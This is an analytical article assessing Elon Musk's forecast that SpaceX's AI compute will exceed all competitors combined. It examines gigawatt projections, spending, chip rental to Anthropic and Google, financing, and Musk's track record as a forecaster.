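By the IEA's numbers the claim looks surprisingly easy. If SpaceX had 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, it would need to grow by only 19 per cent a year to reach 22 by the end of 2030, or by 50 per cent a year to reach 44. (SpaceX's nameplate figures aren't quite comparable with the IEA's. They leave out cooling, which makes them too low, but they assume that every chip runs at full power, which makes them too high.)

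The IEA's projection and Musk's plan are unlikely to both be right. The IEA projects that the whole world will add about 9 gigawatts of AI load a year, while SpaceX alone wants to add 10 in 2027. Amazon and Google spend much more than SpaceX does. If SpaceX can find the power, chips and customers for 10 gigawatts in a year, its rivals can probably add much more than the IEA expects, and SpaceX would then need to add more to exceed them combined.

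Europe 2031's total better fits a world in which SpaceX has 13 gigawatts in 2027. SpaceX would then have to double its compute every year for the next four years to reach 210 gigawatts by the end of 2031, nearly three-quarters of all the compute Europe 2031 forecasts for the United States. When the FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November, it allowed at most a million satellites. A million AI1 satellites would supply 150 gigawatts, so SpaceX would need another 60 on the ground.

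Musk's claim is most plausible if AI capacity on Earth nearly stops growing, which is roughly what he predicts. If it stays near the IEA's figures, SpaceX would exceed everyone else combined in its first year of launching 100 gigawatts a year. If it grows as Europe 2031 forecasts, SpaceX would need more than four years at that rate to match it. SpaceX would then be launching only about a quarter as much AI each year as there was on Earth, whereas Musk claimed in February that it would launch more than the total.

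Spending is a rough measure of where SpaceX stands today. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion, of which $16.4 billion went on AI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Amazon spent over $77 billion in a quarter, and Google's annual budget works out to about $51 billion a quarter. Those two figures add up to six and a half times SpaceX's spending, before counting Microsoft, Meta or anyone in China. SpaceX does seem to get more for its money. Cape Fear Advisors estimated its cost at no less than $22.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with roughly $28 to $37 billion at other companies that rent out AI chips. At best, that lower cost narrows the gap to about four times.

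Comparing AI with rockets is misleading. SpaceX came to dominate launches against a handful of competitors, most of which threw away their rockets after each flight and had little reason to change. In AI, it faces several companies that have larger budgets and can buy the same chips. Musk said in October that his team might at some stage install power and cooling faster than all its competitors combined, since SpaceX already launched about 90 per cent of the mass going to orbit. SpaceX could do so for a quarter or two, but to do it for years, it would have to keep a lead in construction that Amazon and Google could largely close by hiring its contractors or paying more for turbines.

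### Renting to rivals

SpaceX earns much of its AI revenue by renting out data-centre capacity. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that it signed a contract with Anthropic in May and another with Google in June. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent Colossus 1, the first of SpaceX's two big Memphis data centres. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the contract runs until May 2029.

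In the second quarter, new contracts to rent out chips brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in revenue at SpaceX's AI division, or about 62 per cent. The rest included advertising and subscriptions on X, which SpaceX counts as part of its AI business. The Next Web wrote that SpaceX's AI money came "almost entirely" from renting out chips, which is true of the growth in revenue but not of the total.

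Anthropic's contract may be less firm than it looks. At $1.25 billion a month, it would bring in about $45 billion over three years, but SiliconANGLE put contracted sales from all of that quarter's cloud agreements at $14.1 billion. The most likely explanation is that customers can leave early and SpaceX counts only what they are bound to pay. By August, SpaceX had signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October, which is a short commitment for chips that last five years.

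Rental is profitable so far. The AI division, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter after a loss of $1.26 billion in the second. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the division's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, passing Starlink's. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said in August that new computers paid for themselves in less than a year.

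His figure is hard to reconcile with the company's average. Cape Fear Advisors put SpaceX's AI revenue at about $15 a year per watt of compute. At that rate, a gigawatt that costs $22.5 billion would take a year and a half to earn back its price, and longer after running costs. The newest contracts may pay better than the average. Morningstar published an even more optimistic estimate from PitchBook, which takes a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an early draft of the prospectus and concludes that Anthropic's payments could recover SpaceX's investment in under a month. That cost must leave out the chips, which are by far the most expensive part.

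Should this compute count towards SpaceX's lead? In one sense it should, because SpaceX owns it and can take it back when the contracts end. But while Anthropic uses it to train and run Claude, it strengthens a rival. Suppose SpaceX owns *S* gigawatts and everyone else owns *R*. If SpaceX rents out a fraction *r* of its compute, it uses *S*(1 − *r*) itself, and everyone else uses *R* + *rS*. To use more than everyone else combined, it needs

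$$S(1-r)>R+rS,\quad\text{or}\quad S(1-2r)>R$$

If SpaceX rents out none of its computing capacity, it only has to own slightly more than everyone else combined to use more than they do. If it rents out 30 per cent, it has to own more than two and a half times as much as they do. If it rents out half or more, it cannot use more than everyone else combined, however much it builds.

Musk said in August that training Grok might take about 10 per cent of SpaceX's compute. The rest would go to running models and to tenants, and he didn't say how he would divide it. Ten per cent of 13 gigawatts is 1.3 gigawatts, less than OpenAI's whole fleet in 2025 but still a lot for training one family of models. That is roughly consistent with the 440,000-unit cluster, which would draw about 0.9 gigawatts.

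He thinks most of the compute may eventually go to Grok Bot, an agent meant to work like a virtual employee. He said in October that he had never seen a product grow so fast and that people were using it more each week. If many companies adopt it, SpaceX could stop renting chips to Anthropic and use them itself. Anthropic's contract ends in May 2029, which would fit Musk's prediction that xAI would be far ahead that year. If Grok Bot disappoints, SpaceX will still earn money from running other companies' models, as Amazon does with Claude, but few people would count that as winning the AI race.

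PitchBook's analysts argue that renting computers to a direct rival shows Grok isn't what protects SpaceX's business. That seems right for 2026. Grok was months behind in March, and Anthropic led in July with the help of rented computers, despite SpaceX's claims in its prospectus that it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" and that for complex work compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) described SpaceX as fourth in many people's eyes, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

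### Paying for 13 gigawatts

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX would need to spend $225 billion to $362 billion on AI computers in 2027 to end the year with 13 gigawatts. SpaceX spent about $12.7 billion on AI in 2025, according to Bavto (2026), and about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it earned $8.8 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the third quarter. It spent more than twice that on new buildings and equipment in the same quarter, and expects to spend $35 to $40 billion in the fourth. At that rate it would start 2027 with perhaps $65 billion. If its revenue for the year were $100 billion, and its earnings before those deductions were 60 per cent of revenue, as in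 the third quarter, it would have about $125 billion to spend. That is $100 billion less than the cheapest version of the plan requires, and the estimate does not include the cost of rockets, satellites and debt.

SpaceX could probably raise the difference if investors stay enthusiastic. It raised $85.7 billion from its share sale in June and borrowed $25 billion through bonds soon after. New computers would also start bringing in revenue during the year. If revenue averaged $200 billion instead, the shortfall would be about $40 billion. Before the October results, analysts expected SpaceX's capital spending to be $197 billion in 2028, according to Gerut. That is less than Musk's plan needs in 2027.

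The analyst Craig Moffett doubts the demand more than the financing. He argues that spending on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX doesn't disclose in its filings how much it sells to such customers. If most of the money comes from Anthropic and Google, SpaceX depends on two rivals that are building their own data centres and would be the first to leave if they had compute to spare.

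### What Musk stood to gain

Musk made his March predictions three months before SpaceX sold shares to the public on 12 June. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated the market it could eventually sell to at $28.5 trillion, with AI making up 93 per cent of it, according to Morningstar. That figure measures possible sales rather than the company's value, but it shows that SpaceX wanted investors to focus on AI. The AI division had revenue of only about $820 million in the first quarter of 2026. Buyers of the shares were paying mostly for what that division might become, which was also the subject of Musk's prediction that SpaceX would "far exceed" everyone else.

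He also has reasons to be polite about the other companies he names. Google has owned part of SpaceX since 2015 and has rented computers from it since June. Anthropic had been renting computers from him for about two months when he took back his claim that it could never win. These ties don't make his statements wrong, and Anthropic was ahead in July, but they do make his opinions of these companies less independent than they look.

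Musk's financial interest in SpaceX gives reasons both to doubt and to believe his forecast, though. He can't sell his shares until 2027, so he gained nothing from a higher share price for a few weeks in June, although the company did. He has also put tens of billions of dollars of SpaceX's money into AI, which he would hardly need to do if he only wanted to talk up the shares. And investors don't seem to take his forecasts at face value. In August he told them that SpaceX would reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030, and The Next Web's headline reported that the shares fell 11 per cent. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that they were below their June offer price. They rose more than 8 per cent in late trading in October, on the day SpaceX reported a profit.

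### Musk's record as a forecaster

Musk has made a great many predictions with dates attached. These cover several of his businesses and include some that came true:

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017: a giant battery for South Australia within 100 days of the contract | 2017 | Tesla finished on time |
| 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | none |
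| 2024: AI smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | missed |
| 2024: Grok 3 the world's most powerful AI by December | end of 2024 | out in February 2025, when it briefly led Arena |
| 2025: Grok 5 out by the end of the year | end of 2025 | missed, and promised again for 2026 |
| August 2026: the 14th Starship flight at the end of the month | August 2026 | 28 September |
| August 2026: an attempt to catch both Starship stages | end of 2026 | tried in November, caught one |
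| August 2026: over 2 gigawatts of compute | end of 2026 | on course |
| August 2026: revenue of $100 billion a year, at December's rate | end of 2026 | open |
| 2025: more AI compute than everyone else within five years | 2030 | open |

A list chosen by hand can't give a reliable hit rate, but it shows a pattern. Musk does best with hardware his own companies build, when the deadline is months away. He was on time with the battery and the attempt to catch Starship, and only a month late with the rocket's first trip to orbit. He does much worse when software has to reach human ability or when he predicts millions of something.

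Grok falls between these. The first version of Grok 3 came out less than two months late and was very good for its time. But Grok 5 is already about a year behind its original date. In June 2026 Musk also promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, or about six in total. By August he was naming only three more releases for 2026.

Musk has pushed back his forecast of human-level AI by two years in a little over two years. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass any individual by the end of 2025. On the August 2026 call he thought that by the end of 2027 there might be nothing digital that AI couldn't do. But AI improved so much between the two forecasts that the later date is much easier to believe than the earlier one was.

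The revenue prediction will be settled soon. To reach an annual rate of $100 billion, SpaceX needs about $8.3 billion in December alone, compared with an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Musk said in August that this was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would get there if it "basically did nothing". The new six-month contracts add about $1.1 billion a month from October. SpaceX could reach that rate, but it would still need more than $2 billion a month in additional revenue from its other contracts, Cursor, Grok and Starlink.

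His longer forecasts can change drastically within weeks. On 4 August he said that Starship would probably fly at least once a day a year later. On 20 October he expected one flight a week in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second, less than a third of his August figure. His revenue forecast became more optimistic. Before the share sale SpaceX expected to reach revenue of $1 trillion in 2031, and in August it changed the date to 2030. In October Musk said that the annual rate could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors quote him as then handing over to Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, "on that crazy note". At 13 gigawatts, even $500 billion would require more than twice SpaceX's current revenue per watt.

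Musk's 2011 remark about China and rockets deserves some credit, because few people in the American space industry were then worried about Chinese rocket companies. China has since become the most serious long-term competitor in reusable rockets. But SpaceX still carries 80 to 90 per cent of the mass launched to orbit, and Musk gave no date, so his prediction could go unfulfilled for decades without being proved wrong.

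Musk is most often wrong about forecasts like "far exceed everyone else combined." This one requires hundreds of thousands of satellites, daily Starship flights and a new chip factory, and it also depends on what his competitors do, which he can't control. His 2025 claim that xAI would have more AI compute than everyone else within five years can be tested, because it gives a deadline and a measurable quantity. If SpaceX reaches 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, that claim will be much more credible than it is now.
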